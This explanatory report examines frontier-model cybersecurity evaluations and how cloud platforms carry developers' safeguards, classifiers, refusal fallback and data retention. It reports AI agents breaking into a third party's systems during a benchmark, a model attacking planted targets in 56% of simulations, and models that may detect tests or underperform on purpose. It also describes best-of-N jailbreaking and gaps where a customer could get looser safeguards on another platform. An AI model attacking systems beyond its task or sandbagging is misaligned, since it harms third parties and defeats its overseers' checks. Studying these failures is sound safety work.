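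OpenAI's first piece of evidence was a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley's benchmark (2026), which Anthropic describes in its system card, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to write an exploit with V8's main defences switched on. It can earn 16 "flags" for steps that range from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Software checks the flags and rearranges the program's memory between checks, so that an exploit can't rely on an address the model has already seen.

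Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on each flaw five times in each of two modes, for a total of 410 runs. In one mode, the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early, which raised its average from 11.80 flags to 12.61. Across both modes, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 runs, or 54%. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether Astra's 100% counts flags or full exploits, or how many attempts Astra had, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly.

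Even a perfect ExploitBench score could not establish that Astra was Critical, because the benchmark uses known flaws and supplies the fix. OpenAI also worried about contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. The patches for old browser flaws are public, and security researchers often publish explanations of how to exploit those flaws. A model trained on such an explanation may be recalling the answer instead of working it out.

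OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Using recent flaws reduces the concern about contamination to the extent that Astra's training data ended before they became public. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. But the sample is small, and each flaw changes the success rate by five percentage points. If a model exploited 16 of the 20, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar flaws would run from about 56% to 94%.

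During this test, Astra also found two zero-day flaws and used them in an exploit. Since V8's maintainers did not know about the flaws, the training data is very unlikely to have included public explanations of them. OpenAI was still reporting the flaws to the maintainers when it published the result on September 1. These two discoveries matter more for the Critical definition than the perfect score does.

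Experts then led tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that took effect when someone opened a web page file. The chain broke out of the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

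This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software in new ways. It is weaker evidence that Astra can attack many such systems, as OpenAI's definition requires, since the published examples cover only V8, one browser and one operating system. It is also unclear from the announcement how much direction the experts gave. Under OpenAI's definition, the model must work without human intervention, but OpenAI summarizes the finding by saying that Astra can do this "without a person guiding each step", which allows for some help.

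OpenAI probably made the right decision anyway. Classing a model too high mainly causes delay and inconvenience, while classing it too low could put a dangerous model on sale with weak protection. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release. It also stood to gain, because calling a model dangerously capable helps advertise it, but the two zero-day flaws would be hard to dismiss as marketing.

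The published benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue access, which has fewer restrictions than the default product. Testing with this access is right for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but the results are a poor guide for buyers. In OpenAI's tests of proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed most tasks with Blue settings and very few with standard safeguards. A security firm that bought ordinary Astra because of its ExploitBench score would mostly get refusals.

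Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers, but said the model was getting closer to the second. A model reaches the second tier when it can run whole operations by itself, develop new kinds of attack and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic and Astra's developer define their levels differently, so comparing Astra's "Critical" rating with Mythos 5.1's "Tier 1" does not show how far apart the models are.

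### Other ways a test can mislead

Contamination is also a problem outside cybersecurity. Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on a benchmark of mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026. The model's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic says it cannot rule out an overlap. Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

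A benchmark also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. On a test based on flaws in Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5, leaving room for a later model to improve by only five. The test also leaves out Firefox's sandbox, so a score of 98% does not mean the model could break into the complete browser 98% of the time. Anthropic has dropped another cybersecurity benchmark, CyberGym, because of saturation, and OpenAI has replaced some older safety tests for the same reason.

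Simple mistakes also affect published scores. On September 22, 19 days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI changed the model's HealthBench results because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected Fable 5's card two days after launch because several charts were labeled Mythos instead of Fable and the effort setting listed for one benchmark was wrong. Two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its description of a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the test. It is good that both companies correct their documents openly, but anyone who copied the original figures into a comparison may still be using them.

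A capable model may also cheat on a test, so testers have to check how it got the right answer. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI later simulated the situation with ExploitGym's hardest tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so the figures do not describe normal use.

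Models may also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, or underperform on purpose, so a low score does not prove that an ability is missing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises the first of these concerns about Mythos 5.2.

### What outside testers found

On some benchmarks, outside scores are close to Anthropic's own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. On Toolathlon, Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are about three points higher than the leaderboard's. Anthropic attributes this to runs in which the benchmark's software produced nothing, which the leaderboard counts as failures. These comparisons suggest that Anthropic runs public benchmarks fairly, but they provide no evidence about the tests it keeps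 private.

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of professional work. On GDPval-AA v2, which covers 44 occupations, Fable 5.1 scored 1853, ahead of Opus 5 at 1824 and Fable 5 at 1723. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by only 1694 to 1685, and Opus 5 did better on presentation. By November 9, Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.2 on the same test by 1800 to 1785, according to the table that Vonk reproduced. A state-of-the-art claim can therefore go out of date within about two months, sometimes because of a cheaper model from the same company.

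METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic included the findings in its system card. The model did very well in a race to train a small language model on a limited budget, a task with a clear measure of success, but performed below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like the race, in which case that score would overstate their ability at other work.

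For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR is more independent than a developer's own staff, but not completely so. Anthropic supplied much of the information and could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text and was not paid. METR also made its observations on an early version of the model on September 23, and Anthropic could have changed the model before releasing it on November 9.

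## What cloud documentation shows about who runs the model

Whether a cloud customer gets the protection the developer tested depends first on which company operates the model. Developers and cloud companies now clearly state who the operator is for most products, but they publish much less about how each safeguard works on a given platform.

### Owning the machines and running the model

A model sometimes runs on machines that its operator doesn't own. By late 2026, Anthropic was operating Claude on infrastructure owned by each of the three largest cloud providers.

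The biggest change was in Microsoft Foundry. During the preview, Anthropic ran every Claude model there on its own infrastructure, and customers reached it through Azure. When Microsoft announced general availability on June 29, 2026, it said Azure would process the requests but "Anthropic operates the inference". Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic also remained the seller. Some Claude models therefore moved to Microsoft's machines while Anthropic continued to operate them. By default, Foundry now puts a new deployment on Azure if the model can run there, which the Fable and Mythos models cannot.

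When Anthropic's safety systems flag content on Azure-hosted models, Anthropic stores that content in Azure for its own staff to review and keeps the classifiers' scores on its own systems. This is good evidence that Anthropic runs its classifiers on these models and sees the results.

Google used to offer Claude only as a service it operated itself, now called "Google managed". According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google bills customers for this service, sets usage limits, governs the data and decides when to retire a model. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced a second, "Anthropic managed" option in October. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says that this version also runs on Google Cloud, although Anthropic operates it.

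Claude Platform on AWS has moved in the same direction. At its launch in May, AWS (2026) warned that Anthropic would process customers' data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic now uses AWS infrastructure for any workspace created since September 18. It still directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

It is less clear who runs OpenAI's models on Google Cloud. OpenAI announced them on October 21, starting with a private preview for selected business customers. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) notes that the models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, but neither company had said who operates them from day to day.

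### Terms, bills and suspensions

The cloud company bills for every product in the table below. The product pages rarely include information about suspension, so the last column is an inference from who controls the sign-in and who runs the service.

| Product | Who runs the model | Main terms | Who could cut a customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's terms and a licence for the model | AWS |
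| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's terms | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, plus the AWS customer agreement | Anthropic or AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Azure Marketplace terms, with Anthropic as seller | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| Models sold by Azure, in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's terms | Microsoft |
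| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google Cloud's terms, plus separate terms for some models | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | A Google Cloud Marketplace subscription to Anthropic's service | Anthropic or Google |

LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software vendor's guide from June, is the source for the separate terms on Google Cloud. It told customers to accept terms for Fable 5 in Google's model catalogue.

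A firm that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS creates an organisation with Anthropic, and Anthropic can restrict it. An ordinary Bedrock customer has no such organisation, so Anthropic has no account to suspend and depends on AWS to act. The rules can still be Anthropic's, as in the sample refusal in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, where the request "was blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy".

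Because of this division, Anthropic's ban on a direct customer does not by itself close the customer's AWS account. The ban would carry over only if the two companies exchanged information about offenders or if AWS caught the same person through its own checks. Programmes such as Anthropic's for Mythos avoid this problem by requiring Bedrock customers to link their AWS accounts to Anthropic accounts.

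### Which safeguards reach a cloud customer

Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, does not include Fable's classifiers. If a cloud company received the weights and ran them without any classifiers, it would be offering everyone something close to Mythos.

The table sorts the safeguards by what each needs to work. A "closed" model here is one whose weights the developer has not published.

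| Safeguard | What it needs | Developer runs the model | Cloud runs a closed model | Cloud runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Only the weights | Present | Present | Present, unless someone has retrained that copy |
| Classifiers that read text | A program that checks requests or answers | Developer runs them | Cloud has to run them | Only if the cloud adds its own |
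| Probes and activation classifiers | Numbers from inside the model | Developer runs them | Cloud has to build them into its serving software | Cloud would have to obtain or train its own |
| Live monitoring of the model's actions | The conversation, the tool use and ideally the working notes | Developer runs it | Cloud has to run it | Only if the cloud adds its own |
| Stricter limits for risky accounts | The account's identity and history | Developer decides, though a cloud may hold some identity data | Cloud holds the account, so the developer needs its help | Cloud's own rules |
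| Review of past traffic | Stored prompts and outputs | Developer | Cloud, unless it shares the data | Cloud |
| Suspension | Control of the account or the service | Developer, or the cloud that handles sign-in | Cloud | Cloud, but the customer can take the same model elsewhere |

AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* provides direct evidence that somebody runs the classifiers for Fable on Bedrock. It describes blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and the life sciences and warns that refusals are "materially higher than on previous Claude models". That fits the wide safety margin Anthropic has described. AWS does not explain how the classifiers work, so a customer can't confirm that Bedrock uses the same probe, second-stage model and settings as Anthropic's own service.

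The two companies' lists of restricted subjects also differ. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general category for other harms. AWS's page for Fable 5.1 mentions only the first two. Anthropic says its billing rules for all five categories apply on every platform, which suggests but does not confirm that all five can lead to refusals on Bedrock.

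Customers can partly tell from a refusal which safeguard acted. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself, and says that the category in the reply identifies the classifier. A customer with access to Fable on two platforms could send the same harmless prompts to both and compare how often each returned a cybersecurity block.

### OpenAI's rules for risky accounts on Bedrock

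OpenAI's stricter limit for risky accounts is the hardest safeguard to reproduce on another company's cloud. Astra's training for that limit comes with the weights, but someone has to decide which customers to apply it to.

AWS controls the accounts on Bedrock. According to OpenAI's guide to its models there, AWS doesn't share prompts or answers with OpenAI under the two retention settings the guide discusses, so OpenAI lacks the conversations it would ordinarily use to judge an account.

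The arrangement could still work if AWS assessed the accounts itself, using rules from OpenAI, and switched on the stricter limit. AWS could also send OpenAI a summary, such as how often a classifier had flagged an account, without sending the conversations. Or Bedrock could apply one limit to every customer. If it applied the standard limit, a customer whom OpenAI had restricted directly could get more permissive answers by moving to AWS. If it applied the stricter limit, Astra on Bedrock would refuse much ordinary security work.

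Neither OpenAI's guide nor AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains which of these happens. The latter mentions AWS's own controls for securing workloads and auditing use, but none of OpenAI's safeguards. Bedrock can give different customers different restrictions, since AWS offers Daybreak models under separate names to approved accounts. This shows how AWS loosens a limit for customers who apply, but it isn't evidence that AWS also tightens limits for customers who look suspicious.

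The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's live monitor for unauthorised actions. The monitor has gaps in its coverage of OpenAI's own products, and neither the Bedrock guide nor the launch notice mentions it. A firm that plans to let Astra run commands or change files through Bedrock should ask AWS whether anything can pause a task. Unless AWS confirms that something can, the firm should assume it needs its own controls.

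### What happens to a blocked Fable request

AWS wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that harmful prompts "fall back to receive a response from Opus 4.8 instead", which seemed to promise Bedrock customers the same fallback that Anthropic had advertised. But on its technical page for the model, AWS told customers that the interface would return a refusal and that they should treat handling it as a main part of their program.

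The technical page was right about Bedrock. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed automatic fallback as available only on Anthropic's own API and Claude Platform on AWS, and as unavailable on Bedrock, Google's service and Foundry. The launch post probably reused a general description of Fable 5 that nobody had checked against Bedrock.

On Anthropic's API, too, the customer's program has to request automatic fallback, either by naming up to three models or by letting Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. Otherwise the customer gets the refusal. By November, the position on each platform was as follows:

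| Platform | Can the provider retry a blocked Fable request automatically? |
|---|---|
| Claude API | Yes, in beta, if the customer switches it on |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Yes, in beta, if the customer switches it on |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Unclear |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | No; the customer's program has to retry |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | No; the customer's program has to retry |
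| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | No; the customer's program has to retry |

Anthropic's own pages leave it unclear whether fallback works automatically on Claude Platform on AWS. The current fallback guide no longer lists the platform among those with automatic retries. But on the platform's page, Anthropic promises the same features as its direct API, with listed exceptions that don't include fallback. It is safer for customers to test fallback before relying on it.

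The documentation for Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing models, supports the rest of the table. If a tester asks Inspect to use fallback models on Bedrock, Google's service or Azure, Inspect issues a warning and ignores the setting. The same benchmark could therefore produce different scores on Anthropic's API and on Bedrock, because Opus would have answered some of the questions only on Anthropic's API.

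Suppose a company runs a coding assistant on Bedrock. An employee asks Fable 5.1 to check a login page for weaknesses, and a classifier wrongly flags this as preparation for an attack. AWS returns a reply that contains no answer but gives the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". If the classifier acts after the model has begun to write, the reply may contain part of an answer, which Anthropic tells customers to discard.

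The reply also carries the standard code for a successful request, so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal, and the employee may see a blank screen. The company's program has to detect the refusal, send the conversation to another model and show the employee the new answer. Anthropic recommends using that model for the rest of the conversation, since Fable would probably refuse again.

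Anthropic supplies software that can do this on any platform, so customers don't have to write the whole procedure themselves. They still have to install it, choose the fallback models, and make sure it covers every part of a program that calls Fable, including any agents that the main agent starts.

Handling refusals matters more in long tasks. Suppose that an agent calls Fable 50 times during a job and each harmless call has an independent 1% chance of triggering a classifier. At least one call would be refused in about 39% of jobs (1 − 0.99^50), and a program that can't handle refusals would fail on those jobs. Real refusals tend to cluster in particular subjects, so some customers would see almost none and others far more.

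Switching models can also cost extra. A provider can keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a prompt cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it all for each new message. Another model can't use that copy and has to make its own, which costs more than reading an existing one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a token that can be included in the refusal, which the customer can redeem to avoid the extra charge. For Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS accepts the token for retries on Opus 5 or Opus 4.8.

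The lack of automatic fallback does not in itself make Bedrock less safe, because the classifier has already blocked Fable's answer. It mainly hurts people with harmless requests, who get no answer unless the customer has prepared for a refusal. With automatic fallback, Anthropic also restricts which models can answer instead. A customer who writes its own retry can send the request to any model it has access to, including another developer's, but so can a direct customer of Anthropic.

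### Paying for refusals

In June, AWS did not charge for a Fable 5 request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. Anthropic has since introduced charges on every platform for such refusals in three categories: biology, building competing AI models, and extracting private reasoning. Anthropic says it is doing this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

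The charge is a weak deterrent for short prompts. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens, which cost about 0.4 cents at Fable 5's price of $10 per million, so 1,000 failed attempts would cost about $4. If each attempt needed a 100,000-token conversation, 1,000 attempts would cost about $1,000 without prompt caching.

Anthropic chose these three categories because, as of September, it measured few false positives in them. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output, which suggests that mistaken blocks in cybersecurity were still too common to bill customers for. This policy is one of the few public signs of how error rates differ between subjects.

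### What OpenAI's models lack on Bedrock

A model with the same weights can offer different features on different platforms. OpenAI lists the features missing from its models on Bedrock as of July 13, 2026, about two months before Astra became available there.

| Not available on Bedrock | What the feature does |
|---|---|
| Computer use | Lets the model operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard |
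| Shell tool | Lets the model run commands |
| Hosted file search | Searches documents that the customer has uploaded |
| Remote MCP servers | Connects the model to outside tools through a shared standard |
| Programmatic tool calling | Lets the model write code that uses several tools |
| Multi-agent | Has several agents work on one task |
| Pro mode | Puts more computing into difficult questions |
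| Image generation tool | Creates images |
| WebSocket connections | Keep a connection open instead of starting a new one for each request |
| Service tiers | Offer a choice of processing speeds and prices |

Bedrock did offer web search, image input and function calling, in which the model outputs a request for the customer's own program to carry out. Some of these gaps may have closed. In September, AWS advertised Astra's computer and browser use on Bedrock, but it also mentioned new plugins for ChatGPT Work, so customers may get part of this ability through OpenAI's software.

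The gaps also affect safety. A model that can't run commands through the platform has fewer ways to cause damage there. But a customer can use function calling to build its own tool for running commands, and the company operating the model then sees only what the customer's program sends back. A safeguard designed around OpenAI's tools may work less well with the customer's tool.

Claude also lacks some features on cloud platforms. The Google-managed version cannot run code on Google's servers or use Anthropic's service for managing agents. In Foundry, Claude models hosted on Azure lack the code execution and newer versions of web search available on Anthropic's infrastructure.

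### Filters that the customer can add

Cloud companies also sell their own filters, such as Bedrock Guardrails on AWS and Model Armor on Google Cloud. These are separate from a model's built-in safeguards and are mostly meant for customers who want to protect their own applications. A bank, for example, might use them to stop its customer-service chatbot from insulting people, or to keep the model from following instructions in a malicious document. The filters are optional, so someone who opens an account to plan an attack can leave them off.

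When Microsoft introduced Fable 5 in Foundry, it attributed the limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Anthropic and presented its own guardrails as an addition to them. Microsoft had just launched a setup procedure that recommends and applies controls based on a developer's answers about an agent's users, data, tools and actions. Google Cloud describes Model Armor as protection against threats such as prompt injection and "tool poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a tool that the model relies on.

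Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, shows how limited such a filter can be. By default, the filter blocks text that it rates as medium severity or higher for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Customers can turn it off for individual deployments, and it does not run on calls made through certain other interfaces unless customers add it themselves.

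None of the four categories covers cyberattacks. The violence category includes weapons, so it might catch some requests about biological or chemical weapons. But Microsoft classes violent terms as safe when they appear in a scientific or medical context that suits most audiences. A request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, written in the neutral language of a journal article, could therefore get through. Anthropic built its biology classifier to stop such requests.

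Either the customer's own filter or Anthropic's classifiers can block a harmless request to Fable, so the customer has to find out which one did before fixing the problem. On Bedrock, a refusal with the category "cyber" points to Anthropic's classifier, and changing the customer's own filters will not help.

### Open-weight models on a cloud

Cloud platforms also host open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. The cloud company can run these models without continuing help from the developer. Prompts go to whoever operates the model, not whoever trained it, which can reassure a firm that doesn't want to send data to a developer in China.

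The developer then protects the model mainly through the refusals it trained into the weights, since it cannot see who is using the model or suspend their access. If researchers find a jailbreak, the developer can publish improved weights, but each host decides whether and when to switch to them.

The only remaining safeguards are those the cloud company applies across its platform. AWS can still check for abuse and suspend an account, and Microsoft's default filter can still block violent content. A host could also run a separate safety model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, alongside the main one. The host would have to decide what to block and pay for the extra computing, and no developer would require it to do either.

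Suppose a customer asks both Fable and an open-weight model on Bedrock for a working exploit. Anthropic's classifier is likely to block the request to Fable. The open-weight model may refuse because of its training, but if it doesn't, a general content filter is unlikely to stop the answer. The potential harm depends on whether the open-weight model can write the exploit, so a cloud can safely host a weak model with far less protection than a strong one.

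A determined attacker can avoid the cloud host by downloading the weights and retraining the model to stop refusing. But the largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, and many people who might misuse one lack the hardware and skill to run it. A cloud platform makes the model much easier for them to use, but it also lets the provider notice the misuse and close the account.

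## Rules on storing customers' prompts to detect misuse

A provider can close an abusive account only after it notices the abuse, and some abuse shows only across several exchanges. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of storage for all prompts and outputs on its Covered Models, the Claude models whose abilities it thinks "create elevated risk if misused". Anthropic's *Covered Models* originally listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since added the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. Other Claude models keep their old terms. The rules for Covered Models, which also cover safety review and access, apply on every platform that sells them.

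The storage rule affected businesses with zero data retention but changed nothing for people who use Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Even under a zero data retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

Zero data retention means that no copy of customers' data is kept. For Bedrock, AWS promises zero operator access, which means that no one at the company can read customers' data while it is on its systems. AWS makes an exception for the abuse checks attached to particular models, including the Fable models.

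### Why one exchange is not enough

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times and needs only one version to get through. A single version may look like an oddly worded question, but hundreds from one account in an hour look like an attack. Anthropic adds that espionage and extortion campaigns can also be invisible until its classifiers compare many requests.

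Stored prompts can help a provider detect misuse because several requests together can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other customers to ask for help with certain tasks, such as listing every computer on a network. One such request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's from 0.01% to only 0.03%. Ten different requests of this kind, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and raise the chance to about 86%. The real figure would be lower because the requests would not be fully independent. A penetration tester, for example, might make most of them in an ordinary week. An attacker could also make each request from a different account, and the provider would learn little unless it could link the accounts.

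A provider could do some of this without storing any text. In April 2026, before Fable 5, AWS looked for recurring behaviour on Bedrock using only its classifiers' scores for requests. It stored no prompts or outputs, and its staff could not read them. Adding up scores would be enough to detect the ten requests in the example, as long as the classifiers already recognised each one as slightly suspicious. Scores would be little use against a new kind of attack, because nobody could reread the old traffic. Anthropic's claim that detection requires stored text is therefore stronger for new attacks than for familiar ones.

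Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues only for "a meaningful period of time". The length matters because an attacker can spread out the requests. If the attacker in the example sent the ten requests four days apart, no 30-day period would contain more than eight of them, and the highest probability the provider could calculate would fall from 86% to about 40%.

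### Why banks, hospitals and law firms object

Most objections concern who holds and reads the data, and few customers dispute that monitoring is useful. Anthropic concedes this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's staff lack the training and clearance that these firms' own staff have to read such material.

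US law requires hospitals to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any company that handles patient records for them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a Reddit user whose organisation used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS. The user asked whether Anthropic would now sign one too. Anthropic offers these agreements for the services it operates itself, but its health-data terms do not cover Bedrock.

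European firms also worry that US authorities could obtain their data. Securosis, a security research firm, warned that Anthropic's access would expose the data to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. AWS is also American, so its European customers already faced this risk, but Anthropic's access gives the authorities a second company from which to demand the data. A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the rule a "deal breaker".

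The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, concerns personal data and allows companies to store it if they have a legal basis and follow certain rules. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore went too far in reporting that storing proprietary data would violate the GDPR. InfoQ came closer to the practical burden when it said that a firm would have to amend its data contracts, add Anthropic to its list of companies that process data, and check its legal basis for each use.

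Microsoft apparently found the rule difficult as well. On June 11, two days after Fable 5 went on sale, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that the company had limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the 30-day requirement. The report is secondhand, and Microsoft may have had another motive, because it was already moving its programmers from Anthropic's Claude Code to its own GitHub Copilot. Still, a bank's hesitation is easy to understand if a company that sells the model needed a legal review before its own staff could use it freely.

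Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements firms had already negotiated. This was true for Fable traffic, but a firm could keep its agreement by staying with older models. Forrester's warning about suppliers is harder to act on, because a software company can switch its product to Fable without its customers knowing, which puts their data under storage terms they never reviewed.

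### How the terms on Bedrock changed

When AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock on June 9, it allowed only one retention setting for the model, "provider_data_share". Customers had to agree that AWS could share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days and that people might review them. InfoQ noted that no developer of an earlier Bedrock model had seen customers' data.

AWS and Anthropic described the arrangement differently. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic told Bedrock customers in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, published the same month, that the data would stay in their AWS environment. Securosis suggested that both accounts could be true if the data stayed on AWS's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. But neither company had confirmed this in writing, so a customer's lawyers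 could not establish who would have the data.

AWS has since changed the terms. It now keeps the data itself, and its own staff carry out any human review. AWS calls "provider_data_share" a legacy setting and states that sharing content with developers is "not supported today". It does not say whether Anthropic received any customer's prompts under the June terms.

AWS gives no date for the switch, but it came after June 12 and most likely before November 9. InfoQ's report shows that the sharing requirement was in force until AWS withdrew Fable 5 on June 12. An undated version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes AWS as doing the review. That version lists Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2, so AWS probably wrote it between September 1, when Fable 5.1 went on sale, and November 9, when Fable 5.2 did. Anthropic's policy doesn't help date the switch, because in both June and July Anthropic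 described the data as staying in AWS.

Securosis most strongly criticized how AWS introduced the setting. Firms had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the developers, and AWS changed that without warning when it launched the model. Anyone with a suitable key could switch a whole account to data sharing with a single command. The command appeared in a different log from other Bedrock activity, so security software that monitored only the usual log would miss it. AWS published instructions for blocking the setting across a company only after the launch.

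AWS responds that customers always control their own retention. If a firm has chosen zero retention and an employee calls a model that requires storage, AWS returns an error instead of storing the data. This protects firms that leave the setting alone, but in June it did not protect a firm from an employee who changed the setting to try the new model. The later terms remove the objection to Anthropic's access. AWS promises on its general security page that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers", which is consistent with those terms but not with the ones it announced in June.

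### Bedrock's ordered settings

Bedrock has four retention settings, in order from the least permissive to the most.

| Setting | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores no prompts or outputs |
| default | AWS follows the model's ordinary policy and may store data to detect abuse |
| aws_review | AWS may store data, and its staff may read it if the model's developer requires human review |
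| provider_data_share | Formerly sharing with the developer; now has the same effect as aws_review |

Each model has a minimum setting, and a request succeeds only if the customer's setting is at or above it. Customers can choose a setting for a whole account or for one project within it. A project's own setting takes priority, but a project marked "inherit" uses the account's setting.

Suppose a bank sets its account to "none". When a programmer calls Fable 5, which requires at least "aws_review", AWS returns an error. The bank then creates a project for testing its own software and sets that project to "aws_review". Programmers in the project can call Fable 5, and AWS keeps everything they send and receive for up to 30 days.

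If the bank calls Claude Opus 4.8 in the same project, AWS still stores nothing. Opus 4.8 works with the setting at "none", and a more permissive setting allows storage but does not cause it. The bank's other projects still inherit "none", so they cannot use Fable 5.

Projects exist on only one of Bedrock's two endpoints, so if a program uses the other one, the bank must change the setting for the whole account in that region. If the bank lets AWS process requests in several regions, AWS stores each copy in the region that handled the request, which could violate a rule that data must stay in one country. The bank can impose a company-wide policy that allows storage but forbids human review, though this makes the Fable models unavailable.

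AWS is also inconsistent about what its staff may read. *Data retention* says AWS may review Fable data "on any request", while *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A law firm with privileged documents would want AWS to confirm the narrower rule in its contract.

### OpenAI's models and the other clouds

For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except the open-weight ones, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier flags, whereas it stores all traffic for Fable. It keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to store any.

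This exposes much less of an honest customer's data, but it works only if at least one part of an attack is suspicious enough by itself for the classifier to flag it. In the example of the ten requests, none of which looks alarming alone, AWS might keep no text to analyse. The lighter rule also applies to Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, so how much traffic AWS stores depends more on the developer's policy than on how dangerous the model is.

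| Product | What the provider keeps by default | Who handles the stored data | What a zero-retention customer must do to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on the Claude API or Claude Platform on AWS | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic | Turn on storage for a particular workspace |
| Fable in Amazon Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | Set a project or account to aws_review |
| Most OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | Ask AWS for an exemption |
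| Fable in Microsoft Foundry | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic | Create a separate Azure subscription |
| Fable on Google Cloud, Google managed | All traffic, 30 days | Google | Turn on storage in Google Cloud |
| Fable on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | All traffic, 30 days | Anthropic | Turn on storage, as on the Claude API |

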